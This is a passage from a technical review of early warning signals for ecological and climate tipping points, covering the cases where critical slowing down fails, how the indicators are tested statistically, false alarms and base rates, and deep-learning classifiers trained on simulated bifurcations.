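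Kramers' formula assumes noise made of many small pushes. Some natural noise is heavy-tailed: rare pushes are enormous compared with typical ones. A system then usually leaves its bowl in a single large push, so its chance of escape depends on the width of the bowl rather than the height of the ridge. Small daily fluctuations are poor predictors of these large pushes.

Recovery speed becomes important again when shocks come close together. In the fold with μ = 0.25, the ball rests one unit from the ridge. A push of 0.6 toward the ridge leaves it inside the bowl. A second push of the same size sends it over only if it comes within about 0.8 time units of the first, before the ball has rolled back far enough. Measured recovery speed can therefore indicate how vulnerable a system is to repeated shocks, but not when they will come.

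Outside conditions can also change abruptly. If a new sewage outlet pushes the lake's nutrient load past the threshold in one week, the lake has no time to slow down first. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, include such large external changes among the causes of rapid shifts that would occur without critical slowing down beforehand.

The collapse may come long after the system crosses the threshold. If the control parameter stops a small distance d past the fold, the stable state no longer exists, but the system takes a time of about π/√d to drift through the place where it used to be. For d = 0.0001, this is over 300 time units. During this drift the lake still looks clear and its fluctuations may be slow, even though it has already crossed the threshold. Hastings and colleagues call the eventual shift long-transient tipping. Because of the delay, the system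 can still recover if conditions are reversed soon enough.

### Slowing in a direction that nobody measures

Recovery always slows before a smooth fold, but only along one direction. In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) simulated a prey species with juveniles and adults, and a predator that eats only the adults. They raised the predator's death rate in small steps, and the predators collapsed when it reached about 0.553. They used 50,000 time units of data at each step, so short records cannot explain their result.

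Neither the predator's numbers nor those of the adult prey signaled that the predator was about to collapse. The number of juvenile prey gave a clear signal if random disturbances affected only the juveniles or affected all three groups independently. When disturbances affected only the adults, or affected all three groups identically, as a harsh winter might, no group showed a signal, and the autocorrelations even fell as the collapse approached.

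In the model, predators increase whenever there are more than a certain number of adult prey, so they hold the adults near that number. Crowding limits the juveniles, but this feedback fades to nothing at the fold, so a surplus of juveniles lingers. A surplus of adults feeds more predators, which reduce the adults below their usual number, and the resulting shortage of births cancels the earlier excess. Disturbing the adults therefore barely moves the system in its slow direction.

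Boerlijst and colleagues point out that fisheries often count only the older fish, which is the wrong group to monitor in this model. They found the same lack of warning at the model's other tipping point and in a more detailed model with a full range of body sizes. They conclude that ecologists should give up the hypothesis of universal warning signals. That seems right for signals in whatever variable happens to be available, though the theorem about slowing still holds. Chekroun and Lucarini reach a similar view through a more general analysis, finding that whether a signal appears depends jointly on the slow direction, the measured quantity and the direction of the disturbances.

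The warning signal is completely absent only when the disturbances barely push the system along the slow direction or the measurements barely register movement along it. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* analyzes a milder case, in which a measurement mixes a component that is approaching a fold with another that fluctuates steadily. Its variance is then the sum of a growing part and a constant part, and the constant part can hide the growth for most of the approach to the fold.

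Suppose an observer raises an alarm when the variance rises 50% above its value at μ = 1. If the measurement contains only the slow component, the alarm comes at μ = 0.44. If the steady component supplies 90% of the initial variance, the slow component's variance has to grow sixfold, and the alarm comes at μ = 0.03. Extrapolating from this mixed measurement as if it contained only the slow component also makes the threshold seem further away than it is. The paper therefore warns against treating the absence of a signal as evidence of safety.

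Which quantity is measured also matters in systems with inertia. If the ball in the bowl has momentum, the variance of its position grows without limit near the fold, but the variance of its velocity does not change.

The component of a system that recovers most slowly may not be the one that will tip. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) simulated a system in which one component always recovered at about the same moderate rate. The component approaching the fold recovered faster at first and became the slower of the two only later. Because the measured recovery rate follows the slowest component, it showed no clear trend until shortly before tipping.

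### Chaos and sharp corners

The theory of slowing begins with a system that would stay at rest without disturbances. A chaotic system never rests: it fluctuates irregularly even with no noise, and tiny differences in its starting point soon lead to quite different paths. Consider a population whose size each year is

next x = a · x · (1 − x)

where x is a fraction of the size at which the population would destroy its food supply. When the growth parameter a is 4, x wanders chaotically over the whole range from 0 to 1, and the correlation between one year and the next is exactly zero. For any a above 4, x will sooner or later exceed 1, after which the formula gives a negative population, meaning extinction. At a = 4.001 this takes about 100 years on average. Mathematicians call the event at a = 4 a crisis. The range of the fluctuations has grown until it touches the edge of the region from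 which the system can return, and no recovery rate has gone to zero.

Boettiger and colleagues recount an ecological example from a 2010 model by Hastings and Wysham, in which a food chain of three species moved between six patches of habitat. With little random variation in the environment, the species coexisted chaotically. A slight increase in that variation drove the top predator extinct, and the other species settled into a regular cycle. Neither the variance nor the skewness (lopsidedness) of any population changed as the shift approached, although the environment had become more variable.

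The indicators can also move in opposite directions. In a chaotic model by Schreiber, which Boettiger and colleagues reproduce, heavier predation wiped out the prey. Before the prey died out, the variance of its population fell while the autocorrelation rose, so an observer who waited for both to rise would have raised no alarm. It's hard to know how often this matters outside models, because many ecological models can be chaotic but researchers have shown chaos in only some real populations.

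Even a resting state can vanish without slowing if the law of motion has a sharp corner. The derivation for the fold assumed a smooth law. Replace x² with the absolute value of x:

dx/dt = μ − |x|

The stable state is at x = μ and the ridge at x = −μ, and they meet and vanish at μ = 0, as in a fold. But a small disturbance dies away at rate 1 for every positive μ. The ridge moves closer while the bottom of the bowl keeps its curvature, so fluctuations that stay on one side of the corner do not change. Real systems may have such corners, or near-corners, where something such as a pump or safety valve switches on or off. Smoothing the corner restores the slowing, but only within a narrow range near the threshold. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues likewise expect extrapolation from recovery rates to be unreliable in non-smooth systems.

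### One collapse causing another

A neighbouring system may tip one that is far from its own threshold. In dry regions, for example, bare ground can spread into vegetation once rainfall falls below a level called the Maxwell point, which may be well above the level at which an isolated patch of plants would collapse. Boettiger and colleagues note that the landscape as a whole would then show no slowing before the change, because each patch can still be healthy when the bare ground reaches it.

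In a tipping cascade, the neighbours are different systems. In the 2025 simulations by Ashwin and colleagues, a slow "upstream" system affected a "downstream" system that reacted twenty times faster, and each had a fold. To warn of tipping, they estimated the recovery rate from the autocorrelation, fitted a straight line to the square of that rate, and extended the line a fixed time into the future. They then tested how well this method separated runs that tipped within that time from runs that did not.

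For the upstream system alone, the method worked well shortly before the threshold for short-range predictions, but its skill dropped quickly at longer range. For the downstream system, the result depended on how the two systems were connected. The method kept some skill when the effect on the downstream system grew in proportion to the upstream state. When the upstream system affected the downstream one only while the upstream system was tipping, the method did no better than chance except during that tipping.

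In the second arrangement, conditions downstream are steady until the upstream system begins to tip. A pulse then arrives that may or may not be large enough to tip the downstream system, and its size has no effect on the earlier fluctuations. Ashwin and colleagues suggest that melting Greenland ice could act on the Atlantic overturning circulation in a similar way, because fresh water enters the ocean fastest while the ice sheet is tipping. Any warning for the downstream system would then last about as long as the upstream collapse. For an ice sheet this could be a long time, so a useful warning may still be possible.

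Watching only the nearest neighbour may not be enough. Hastings and colleagues describe cascades that skip a system with a high threshold and tip the one beyond it. Their example is the mass protests of the Arab Spring in 2010 and 2011, which skipped some countries as they spread.

The suggestions in the table's last column follow from the mechanisms of these transitions, and most would require some knowledge of the particular system.

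| Type of transition | Is slowing expected? | What else might warn |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-induced | Not in constant conditions. Near a fold it occurs, but the jump often comes first | The size of fluctuations compared with the distance to the ridge; unusually strong noise; records of past jumps |
| Rate-induced | Not in the frozen states. It can appear late and briefly while conditions are changing | The speed of change compared with the speed of recovery |
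| Single shock | No | A forecast of the shock itself; tests of how large a push the system survives |
| Step change in conditions | Not before the step | Direct monitoring of conditions and plans that affect them |
| Fold with a hidden slow direction | Yes, but only in some variables and under some disturbances | Measurements of more variables; small deliberate pushes in several directions |
| Crisis in a chaotic system | No. Variance may stay level or fall | How close the most extreme values come to the point of no return |
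| Fold with a sharp corner | No, or only very near the threshold | Knowledge of what switches on or off, and when |
| Collapse spreading through space | Not in the landscape as a whole | Whether the edges of collapsed areas are advancing |
| Cascade | Often upstream. Downstream, perhaps only once the upstream system is tipping | Monitoring of the upstream system and of its effect downstream |

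## Measuring the signal and counting false alarms

Even when a system slows down before it tips, an observer has to detect the slowing in a single noisy record of limited length. Most studies follow much the same procedure, which Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) set out step by step in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*. They demonstrated it on data from the overgrazing model, in which the grazing rate rose steadily over 1,000 time steps and the plants collapsed at about step 970.

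### From a record to a trend

The analyst chooses a variable and cuts the record off before the collapse, because including the collapse would raise both indicators. The slowing will not show up in a variable that barely changes along the system's slow direction. Morr, Boers and Ashwin (2023), in *Internal noise interference to warnings of tipping points*, show that noise in the system's other directions can also interfere with the indicators unless the analyst measures a suitable quantity.

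Lag-1 autocorrelation requires evenly spaced measurements, so analysts often fill gaps by interpolation, which can create a false signal. Suppose a lake authority measures algae weekly for ten years and then fortnightly, and an analyst fills each missing week with the average of its neighbours. Even if successive measurements are completely unrelated, the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0 to 0.67 when the sampling changes.

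A better instrument can have a similar effect, because measurement error adds variance but no correlation. If half the measured variance is error, a true autocorrelation of 0.8 is measured as 0.4. Cutting the error variance to a quarter raises the measured autocorrelation to 0.64. In both examples the variance falls while the autocorrelation rises, so an analyst who checks both may notice the mistake.

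The next step is to remove any trend, because a steady drift also makes neighbouring values alike. A linear rise of four standard deviations added to a series of unrelated values gives a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.57. Seasonal cycles have a similar effect. Dakos and colleagues smoothed the data with a moving average that gives nearby points the most weight, subtracted the resulting curve, and analysed what was left.

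The width of this average, called the bandwidth, can create or hide a signal. If it is too wide, the curve misses part of the trend, and the remaining drift can look like slowing. If it is too narrow, subtracting the curve removes fluctuations along with the trend, including the slow ones the warning depends on. In the overgrazing data, the standard deviation fell over time at some narrow bandwidths, even though the plants were heading for collapse.

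The analyst then computes the variance and autocorrelation in a window that slides along the record, usually one step at a time. The window is often half as long as the record, which here meant 485 points. Each window shares nearly all its data with the next, so the 486 values of each indicator contain little more information than two values would, one from each half of the record.

Because the windows overlap, a single event can have a lasting effect. If the window is half the length of the record, a violent storm in the second half stays in every window after it first enters, so the variance jumps and remains high. A shorter window would eventually move past the storm, but its estimates would be noisier. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) suggests at least 30 to 50 measurements per window.

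Most studies summarise the trend with Kendall's τ. Across all pairs of indicator values, τ is the fraction in which the later value is higher minus the fraction in which it is lower. A τ of 1 means the indicator rose at every step, and 0 means it had no overall direction. For the autocorrelation of the detrended overgrazing data, τ was 0.94. But τ doesn't measure the size of the rise, so an autocorrelation that rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.51 also has a τ of 1.

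The standard significance test for τ assumes independent values, but values from overlapping windows are far from independent. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* points out that any long enough record will pass this test, with or without a real warning. In the paper's simulation of a stable population, the autocorrelation rose by chance with a τ of 0.7.

A fairer test uses surrogate series, which are artificial records with the same overall variance and autocorrelation as the real one but no systematic trend in either. One way to make them is to split the record into waves of different frequencies, shift each wave by a random amount and add them up again. Shuffling the measurements would destroy the autocorrelation and make almost any natural record look unusual. Dakos and colleagues instead fitted a simple statistical model to the detrended data and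 simulated 1,000 records from it. The analyst uses the same windows to measure the trend in each surrogate. If fewer than 50 of the 1,000 have a trend as strong as the real one, the trend is significant at the usual 5% level.

In the overgrazing data, the autocorrelation passed this test for every combination of window and bandwidth. The standard deviation passed for most, but at the researchers' original settings its p-value was 0.073, above the usual limit of 0.05. The data were 970 evenly spaced points from a system that was certain to collapse, and few field records are nearly as good.

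An analyst who tries dozens of combinations of settings and reports the strongest trend will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time, unless they run the same search on every surrogate. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes note that many studies report a single combination without exploring others. They also caution against testing only for rising trends, because in some models the bowl becomes narrower and steeper as the threshold approaches, so variance and autocorrelation fall. If the direction is uncertain, they recommend testing for both rising and falling trends.

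### Slow systems are harder to measure

These choices would matter less if records were very long compared with the recovery time. A window contains roughly one independent fluctuation per recovery time, and a variance estimated from n independent values has a relative error of about √(2/n). So for a system with a single recovery rate and white noise,

relative error of the variance ≈ √(2 × recovery time / window length)

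A window of 100 recovery times gives an error of 14%. Held and Kleinen's rule follows the same formula, since 50 recovery times give √(2/50), or 20%.

If the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.8, the recovery time is about 4.5 measurements. A window of 100 measurements then covers only 22 recovery times, and the error in its estimated variance is 30%. Even if the system doesn't change, the variance in a second, separate window will be at least double that in the first about one time in twenty.

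The autocorrelation has a standard error of √((1 − 0.8²)/100), or 0.06. Autocorrelations one standard error below and above 0.8, at 0.74 and 0.86, correspond to recovery times of 3.3 and 6.6 measurements, a twofold difference.

The table applies these formulas to a system approaching a fold, with a window of 100 measurements taken one unit of time apart.

| μ | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Equivalent number of independent measurements | Relative error of the variance | Error of the autocorrelation |
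|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 96 | 14% | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 76 | 16% | 0.09 |
| 0.04 | 0.67 | 38 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 20 | 32% | 0.06 |

Slowing therefore makes itself harder to measure. Near the threshold, 100 measurements estimate the variance only as precisely as 20 independent ones would. Measuring ten times as often would leave the error at 32%, because each new measurement would nearly repeat the last. A longer window would reduce the error but mix the latest conditions with earlier ones. The signal also grows, but mostly late in the approach to the threshold.

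Brock and Carpenter (2012), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, found the same difficulty with indicators that assume very little about the system. In their simulations, the indicators generally rose before a transition, but the uncertainty in them became large as the transition approached.

A rise in variance may be detectable before a rise in autocorrelation. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) calculates how many years of data each indicator needs in a simple model approaching a fold. At the point where 50 years were enough to detect the rise in variance with 95% confidence, the rise in autocorrelation required about 75 years of data.

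### When the noise itself changes

A surrogate test can show that an indicator rose by more than chance would explain, but not why it rose. Requiring variance and autocorrelation to rise together rules out rougher weather as the cause, but more persistent weather could still be the cause because it raises both.

Boettner and Boers (2022), in *Critical slowing down in dynamical systems driven by nonstationary correlated noise*, calculated the size of this effect. In their model, a fraction φ of any deviation survives from one step to the next, and a fraction ρ of each disturbance carries over into the next disturbance. The system's lag-1 autocorrelation is then

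autocorrelation = (φ + ρ)/(1 + φρ)

Suppose φ is 0.5. If successive disturbances are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the system's autocorrelation is 0.5. If ρ rises to 0.6, the system's autocorrelation rises to 0.85 and its variance nearly triples, even though it recovers at the same rate. Swapping the values of φ and ρ changes neither the variance nor the autocorrelation. A system that recovers slowly from weakly correlated disturbances can therefore match one that recovers quickly from strongly correlated disturbances on both measures.

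Boettner and Boers simulated a system with no tipping point and raised ρ from 0 to 0.6. Variance and autocorrelation gave false alarms in nearly 100% of runs. Longer records produced more false alarms, because the indicators really were rising and the rise was easier to detect with more data.

Their remedy is to estimate φ and ρ separately. The analyst first fits the record as if the noise were white, then measures the autocorrelation of the residuals, the part of the data that the fit leaves unexplained. In the example, the first step gives 0.85 and the second about 0.25. Their sum is φ + ρ = 1.1, and the second divided by the first is φ × ρ, or about 0.3. The two values must therefore be 0.5 and 0.6, but the analyst needs other evidence to tell which describes the system and which the weather.

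With this correction, false alarms fell to the rate set by the significance threshold. In a model that did tip, the corrected indicator missed slightly more transitions than the standard indicators when the noise was white, because the correction sometimes treated real slowing as an effect of the noise. Morr and Boers (2024), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, point out that changing noise can also hide a real signal. If disturbances become less persistent while the system slows down, the two effects can cancel.

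Interactions between variables can also raise both indicators without slowing, as in Chekroun and Lucarini's two-variable system. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) shows that in such systems the variance and the apparent recovery time both grow with the square of a number that measures how strongly the variables amplify disturbances.

Chekroun and Lucarini propose detecting this with an index that compares the observed speed of relaxation with the speed implied by the size of the fluctuations. For a ball in a bowl the index can't exceed one, so a higher value shows that the variables are amplifying one another. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signals even though they have no critical transitions.

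### Trading missed alarms for false ones

Any indicator needs a threshold for raising the alarm, and a lower threshold means fewer missed transitions but more false alarms. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* tested scores that combine several indicators. With a threshold of one standard deviation, warnings came up to 16 days before a bifurcation, but the false-alarm rate was over 50%. With a threshold of two standard deviations, the false-alarm rate fell to about 10%, and the scores detected up to 65% of real approaches to the bifurcation.

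A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the curve in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen system approaching a tipping point will score higher than a randomly chosen stable one. An indicator that is no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

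In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings used ROC curves to estimate error rates for single records. They studied records from a simulated population driven towards a fold, a laboratory population of water fleas and an Antarctic ice core. They fitted a stable model and a model approaching a fold to each record, then simulated 500 new records from each model. They then tested how well a rising trend in variance, measured by τ, distinguished the two sets of simulated records.

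They compared this with a likelihood method, which fits both models to a record and measures how much better the second explains it. The first two columns of results give the share of real approaches each method detected at a 5% false alarm rate. The last two give each method's false alarm rate when set to detect 90% of real approaches.

| Record | Detected by variance | Detected by likelihood | False alarms from variance | False alarms from likelihood |
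|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population, 40 points | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas, 16 points | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core, 121 points | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

The variance trend did little better than chance for the water fleas and the ice core. Conditions were nearly ideal for the indicator, because the test records came from exactly the kind of model that the theory assumes. The likelihood method usually did better because it tests for the specific pattern that precedes a fold, whereas τ responds to any rise. Its perfect score on the ice core shows that 121 points are enough to distinguish these two models, but not that either model describes an ice age.

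Boettiger and Hastings also object to the habit of fixing the false alarm rate at 5%, since it implies that a false alarm is worse than an unpredicted catastrophe. For a lake, the right threshold depends on how much a needless clean-up would cost and how much damage a collapse would do.

### When the indicators have skill

In *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026) used AUC to map the conditions under which warnings work. They simulated a system with a fold and varied ε, the system's response time divided by the time over which outside conditions change. For each setting, they generated 5,000 series in which the system moved towards the fold and compared them with series in which conditions stayed constant. They stopped every run before the fold so the collapse could not contribute to the signal.

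Sliding-window variance and autocorrelation had skill only when ε was below about 0.1, meaning that conditions changed at least ten times more slowly than the system responded. That limit assumed the best window length, and a poor choice could lower it to less than 0.01.

This seriously restricts climate warnings. Taking 50 years as the timescale of present warming, Clarke and colleagues estimate ε at 0.3 to 6 for the Atlantic overturning circulation, 1 to 4 for the Amazon rainforest and 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet. They call these estimates crude, but none of the six climate systems they list has an ε below 0.1.

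An observer with measurements from many places can avoid the sliding window. If the patches of a forest fluctuate independently, the observer can compute the variance from the differences between them at one moment. With 200 such patches, the error in the variance estimate would be 10%, however slowly each patch recovers. In the simulations by Clarke and colleagues, such spatial indicators kept some skill up to an ε of about 1.

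The advantage disappears when the patches influence one another strongly. Spatial indicators lost their skill once the correlation length, the distance over which fluctuations resemble each other, was about as large as the system. All the patches then rise and fall together and amount to a single measurement. In this model the correlation length also grows as the system approaches the fold, which leaves fewer independent patches.

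Clarke and colleagues conclude that spatial indicators suit forests, where correlations are short, and that indicators over time may suit ocean currents, which move more as a unit, provided that conditions change slowly. But they estimate that the Amazon is at or beyond the limit at which spatial indicators work. Neither method worked when ε was very large, or when both ε and the correlation length were fairly large.

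In other simulations, the system moved away from the fold, so every alarm was false. Spatial indicators gave fewer false alarms than temporal ones, particularly when conditions changed quickly. But all the simulated patches were identical. In a real forest, soil and rainfall vary from place to place, and an analyst would have to subtract these permanent differences before computing the variance.

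### Records chosen because they collapsed

Simulations can include as many stable systems as the researcher wants. Studies of real records have mostly started from a known collapse and looked backwards, which can overstate the evidence.

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this with a California criminal case in which a mathematics instructor testified that the chance of a random person matching the culprit's description was below 1 in 12 million. The lower courts convicted a man who matched, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. A low chance that an innocent person matches the description does not by itself mean a low chance that a matching person is innocent, because among millions of people, several might match by coincidence. Similarly, the chance of a signal before a known collapse is different from the chance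 of a collapse after a signal.

The bias appears in their simulations of chance jumps, in which a population dies out if it falls below a critical size. Conditions stayed constant, but 266 runs collapsed. They analysed the data before each collapse with the standard half-length window and Kendall's τ. Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common in these data than in a random sample of runs from the same model. A second model with two stable states gave a similar result.

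Boettiger and Hastings argue that these signals are not successes, even though the populations did collapse, because at the time of the forecast each population was still strongly pulled back towards its usual size and would probably have recovered. Cutting each record off before its chance excursion began would remove the signal, but in a real record nobody knows when the excursion began, and an earlier cut could also remove a genuine signal.

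Fitting a model of an approaching fold was more robust. The fitted model showed no significant drift towards a bifurcation in any of the 266 cases. Boettiger and Hastings do not claim that this method avoids the bias entirely. They regard replicated experiments as the real solution, because researchers can then count every population, including those that survive.

Even without this bias, the value of an alarm depends on the base rate, the proportion of systems that are near tipping. Suppose an indicator detects 80% of lakes near a tipping point and gives false alarms for 20% of the others. If 50 lakes out of 1,000 are near tipping, the indicator raises 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so only about 17% of its alarms are correct.

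The alarm is still informative, because it raises the estimated chance that a lake is near tipping from 5% to 17%, and its absence lowers that chance to 1.3%. When most systems are safe, reducing false alarms improves the indicator far more than detecting more real cases. Detecting all 50 lakes near tipping would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to 21%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 5% would raise it to 46%.

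The base rate has to come from knowledge of the system. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) therefore first examines whether bee colonies can plausibly tip and whether tipping would produce slowing. It then examines whether realistic data could show the signal and whether the signal distinguishes colonies that collapse from those that survive.

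Whether a 17% chance justifies action depends on how much the action would cost. It could easily justify measuring a lake more often, but it would be weak grounds for closing the farms upstream.

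## Trained classifiers and network indicators

Variance and autocorrelation reduce each stretch of a record to two numbers, and researchers have looked for better warnings in the information these numbers leave out. Some train neural networks on simulated records, and others compare many linked units at a single moment. Most tests so far have used simulated transitions.

### Learning from random models

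A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the program gives the right answers on a set of examples. Training takes many thousands of examples. No field has records of thousands of collapses, so Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) simulated them in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*.

Researchers generated two-variable models in which each variable's rate of change was a polynomial of degree three or lower with random coefficients. They kept the models that settled to a resting state and used software to find the bifurcations that occurred as one coefficient changed. For each bifurcation, they ran two noisy simulations, one with the coefficient moving steadily to the threshold and one with it fixed. They cut each record off before any jump, subtracted the trend and rescaled the remainder. They then trained one classifier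 on 500,000 records of 500 points and another on 200,000 records of 1,500 points.

For a new record, the classifier outputs four probabilities that add up to one: that the record leads to a fold, a transcritical bifurcation, a Hopf bifurcation or no bifurcation. On simulated records held back from training, it had an F1 score of 84.2% for the shorter records and 88.2% for the longer ones. (F1 combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of real cases detected. Guessing among four equally common classes would score about 25%.)

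The harder test used systems that were not used in training. Three were models of a harvested population, a predator and its prey, and a disease whose spread depends on opinions about vaccination. The real data came from Mediterranean sediments that record past losses of oxygen, from ancient climate shifts, and from a laboratory tube in which heated air begins to oscillate loudly.

In six of eight comparisons, the classifier separated approaching transitions from stable cases much better than variance or autocorrelation did. On the ancient climate records, it did about as well as autocorrelation. In the disease model, all three methods were little better than chance when applied to the number of infectious people, but the classifier beat the other two on the share of people who favoured vaccination. It usually gave the highest probability to the correct type of bifurcation, though for the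 tube it chose a Hopf bifurcation only slightly more often than a fold.

Bury and colleagues chose real records in which earlier studies had reported slowing before a known transition. If anything, this should have favoured the standard indicators, so the classifier's lead over them is meaningful. The evidence on false alarms is weaker because the stable records for the sediments were artificial, although those for the tube were real and made at a constant heating voltage.

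Later classifiers gave similar results. Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022) report in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* that their network predicted observed transitions ranging from rapid climate change to population collapse. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* applies the method to systems that change in steps, such as a heart from beat to beat, and again finds fewer missed and false alarms than with variance and autocorrelation.

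### What carries over to new systems

A classifier trained on random polynomial models can work on ocean sediment data because all smooth systems behave like a normal form close enough to a bifurcation, and the random models include the normal forms of all three bifurcations. All three involve slowing, so slowing alone can't distinguish them. Bury and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the classifier also uses the nonlinear terms that linearising drops. As the forces that return the system to equilibrium weaken, it drifts further away, where those forces may be stronger on one side than the other, and its fluctuations become lopsided.

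Lopsidedness in the fluctuations can't distinguish a fold from a transcritical bifurcation, because small disturbances obey the same equation before both, dy/dt = −ky − y². The only difference is how the recovery rate k changes over time. In the training records, where the control parameter changed at a steady pace, k fell linearly before a transcritical bifurcation and ever more steeply before a fold. But if a lake's nutrient load levels off as it nears a fold, so that the remaining distance shrinks as the square of the remaining time, k falls linearly and the detrended record looks like the approach to a transcritical bifurcation.

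Grohganz, Bury and colleagues (2026), in *An Earth system deep learning classifier for tipping point detection*, report that existing classifiers regularly make the opposite error and label transcritical bifurcations as folds. They would then predict a collapse where the change is usually gradual. The team trained a new classifier on only the fold and no-bifurcation records from the 2021 set. It must still give a transcritical record one of these two labels, so they added a check that flags records unlike the training data.

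They applied this classifier to geological records of temperature, carbon and ocean oxygen leading up to known transitions. The results mostly agreed with earlier studies of variance and autocorrelation, but some depended on the stretch of record and on the choice between the 500-point and 1,500-point classifiers.

Preprocessing can also make a trained classifier fail on new data, because different detrending filters leave different fluctuations. Grohganz and colleagues therefore used the same filter as in training, whereas the 2021 study had used a different one on its sediment records. The training noise was white, so the classifier could not learn to distinguish slower recovery from more persistent weather. It also had no examples of chaos, which requires at least three variables in models of this kind, but it still assigns a chaotic record four probabilities that add up to one.

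*Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* describes a network that takes both the state and the known control parameter as input and estimates where tipping will occur. It needs only one of the system's variables because, by a theorem, a run of successive measurements can stand in for the full state if it contains more than twice as many measurements as the system has variables.

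### Fast changes, flickering and missed jumps

Other classifiers target transitions that variance and autocorrelation detect poorly. Huang, Bathiany and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*, used the same sliding-bowl model as Ritchie and Sieber. About 37% of their runs tipped. The team compared 60,000 runs that tipped with 60,000 that did not, all under the same change in conditions. Autocorrelation did not distinguish the two groups, and variance rose in both.

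Huang and colleagues trained a separate network for each lead time. Accuracy was about 60% at 100 time steps before tipping and 95% at 10 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. These lead times are very short. A step is 0.01 time units and the recovery time is 0.5, so 100 steps are two recovery times and 10 steps are a fifth of one. They also counted a run as tipped only once it had moved far outside the range of runs that didn't tip. Ten steps earlier, the system was probably near the edge of its original basin of attraction or already past it.

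The networks gave most weight to the last few states before the forecast, which suggests that they mainly measured how far the system lagged behind its moving equilibrium. This lag is sensible to measure, but a simple threshold on the system's state might work nearly as well. Networks trained at one speed of change often worked at other speeds and on other systems, including the compost bomb. But to choose the right network in practice, an observer would have to know how far away tipping was.

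Another possible warning is flickering, in which noise pushes a system back and forth between two stable states before it settles in the new one. A lake might turn turbid for a few weeks, clear up, and then turn turbid again. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a network on 2,000 simulated records with flickering and 2,000 without. They tested it on six models it had not been trained on, running each model 300 times with flickering and 300 times without. In the runs without flickering, they strengthened the noise for a while and then weakened it, so the variance rose even though the system stayed in one state.

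Variance had an AUC of about 0.5 for most of the six models, and the network scored much higher for all of them. This was a demanding test of false alarms, but it covered only one cause of them. On real data, the network detected flickering in two body-temperature records of dormice about to hibernate and in an Ethiopian sediment record of the end of a wet period in North Africa. It missed flickering in two other dormouse records. The paper presents these two results partly as evidence that the network avoids false positives, but they are missed alarms. None of the real records came from a system that stayed in its original state.

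Some systems normally jump between states at regular intervals, and the danger is that the jumps stop. Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems with slow periodic forcing*, simulated a system that a seasonal cycle pushes from one state to the other and back. As the seasonal push weakens, the old state vanishes later in each half-cycle. Jumps become impossible when the strength of the push falls below about 0.67. If the cycle lasts a year, weakening the push from 1 to 0.72 means the old state vanishes 22 days before the seasonal peak instead of 49. The timing of the jumps gave a better warning than variance or autocorrelation measured between them.

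### Forecasting from variance alone

Simpler methods can also use more than the signal's direction. Masuda's curve-fitting method raises an alarm only after an accelerating curve fits clearly better than a straight line at three successive values of the control parameter. The table gives results from 100 runs of each system, with Kendall's τ for comparison. An estimated threshold counts as close if its error is at most a tenth of the explored range.

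| Simulated system | Average τ of the variance | Runs with an alarm | Close estimates, among runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stable states, approaching a fold | 0.78 | 100% | 70% |
| The same, with unevenly spaced control values treated as even | 0.76 | 93% | 59% |
| The same, with correlated noise as well | 0.84 | 99% | 32% |
| Grazing, approaching a transcritical bifurcation | 0.79 | 96% | 59% |
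| Network of 100 cooperating species | 0.81 | 99% | 55% |
| Steadily growing variance, no bifurcation | 0.87 | 0% | – |

The variance had its highest τ in the system that never tips, so an observer relying on τ would have been most confident about a false alarm. Masuda's method avoided that error, but the test favoured it because the variance grew linearly, a pattern the method treats as harmless. Random disturbances that grew at an accelerating rate might still set off a false alarm.

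The method also used 100 measurements at each of up to 50 values of the control parameter, far more than most field studies have. Masuda did not try it on real data, because there is still little experimental evidence that variance near tipping points rises as steeply as the theory predicts. Researchers have rarely compared the newer methods directly, so it is unclear whether a neural network would do better than this curve.

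### Many units at one moment

When long records are unavailable, differences between places can partly replace them. *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* reports that neural networks trained on spatial features got at least as much warning information from those features as from changes over time. But the units of a real system are seldom alike; a pond with many links to other ponds, for example, may always have more plants than an isolated one.

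Suppose three ponds have plant cover of 4, 6 and 8, because better-connected ponds receive more seeds. The links then weaken, and cover falls to 4, 5 and 6. The variance between ponds drops from 4 to 1, although the system is deteriorating. If we subtract each pond's original cover, the differences are 0, −1 and −2, and their variance has risen from 0 to 1.

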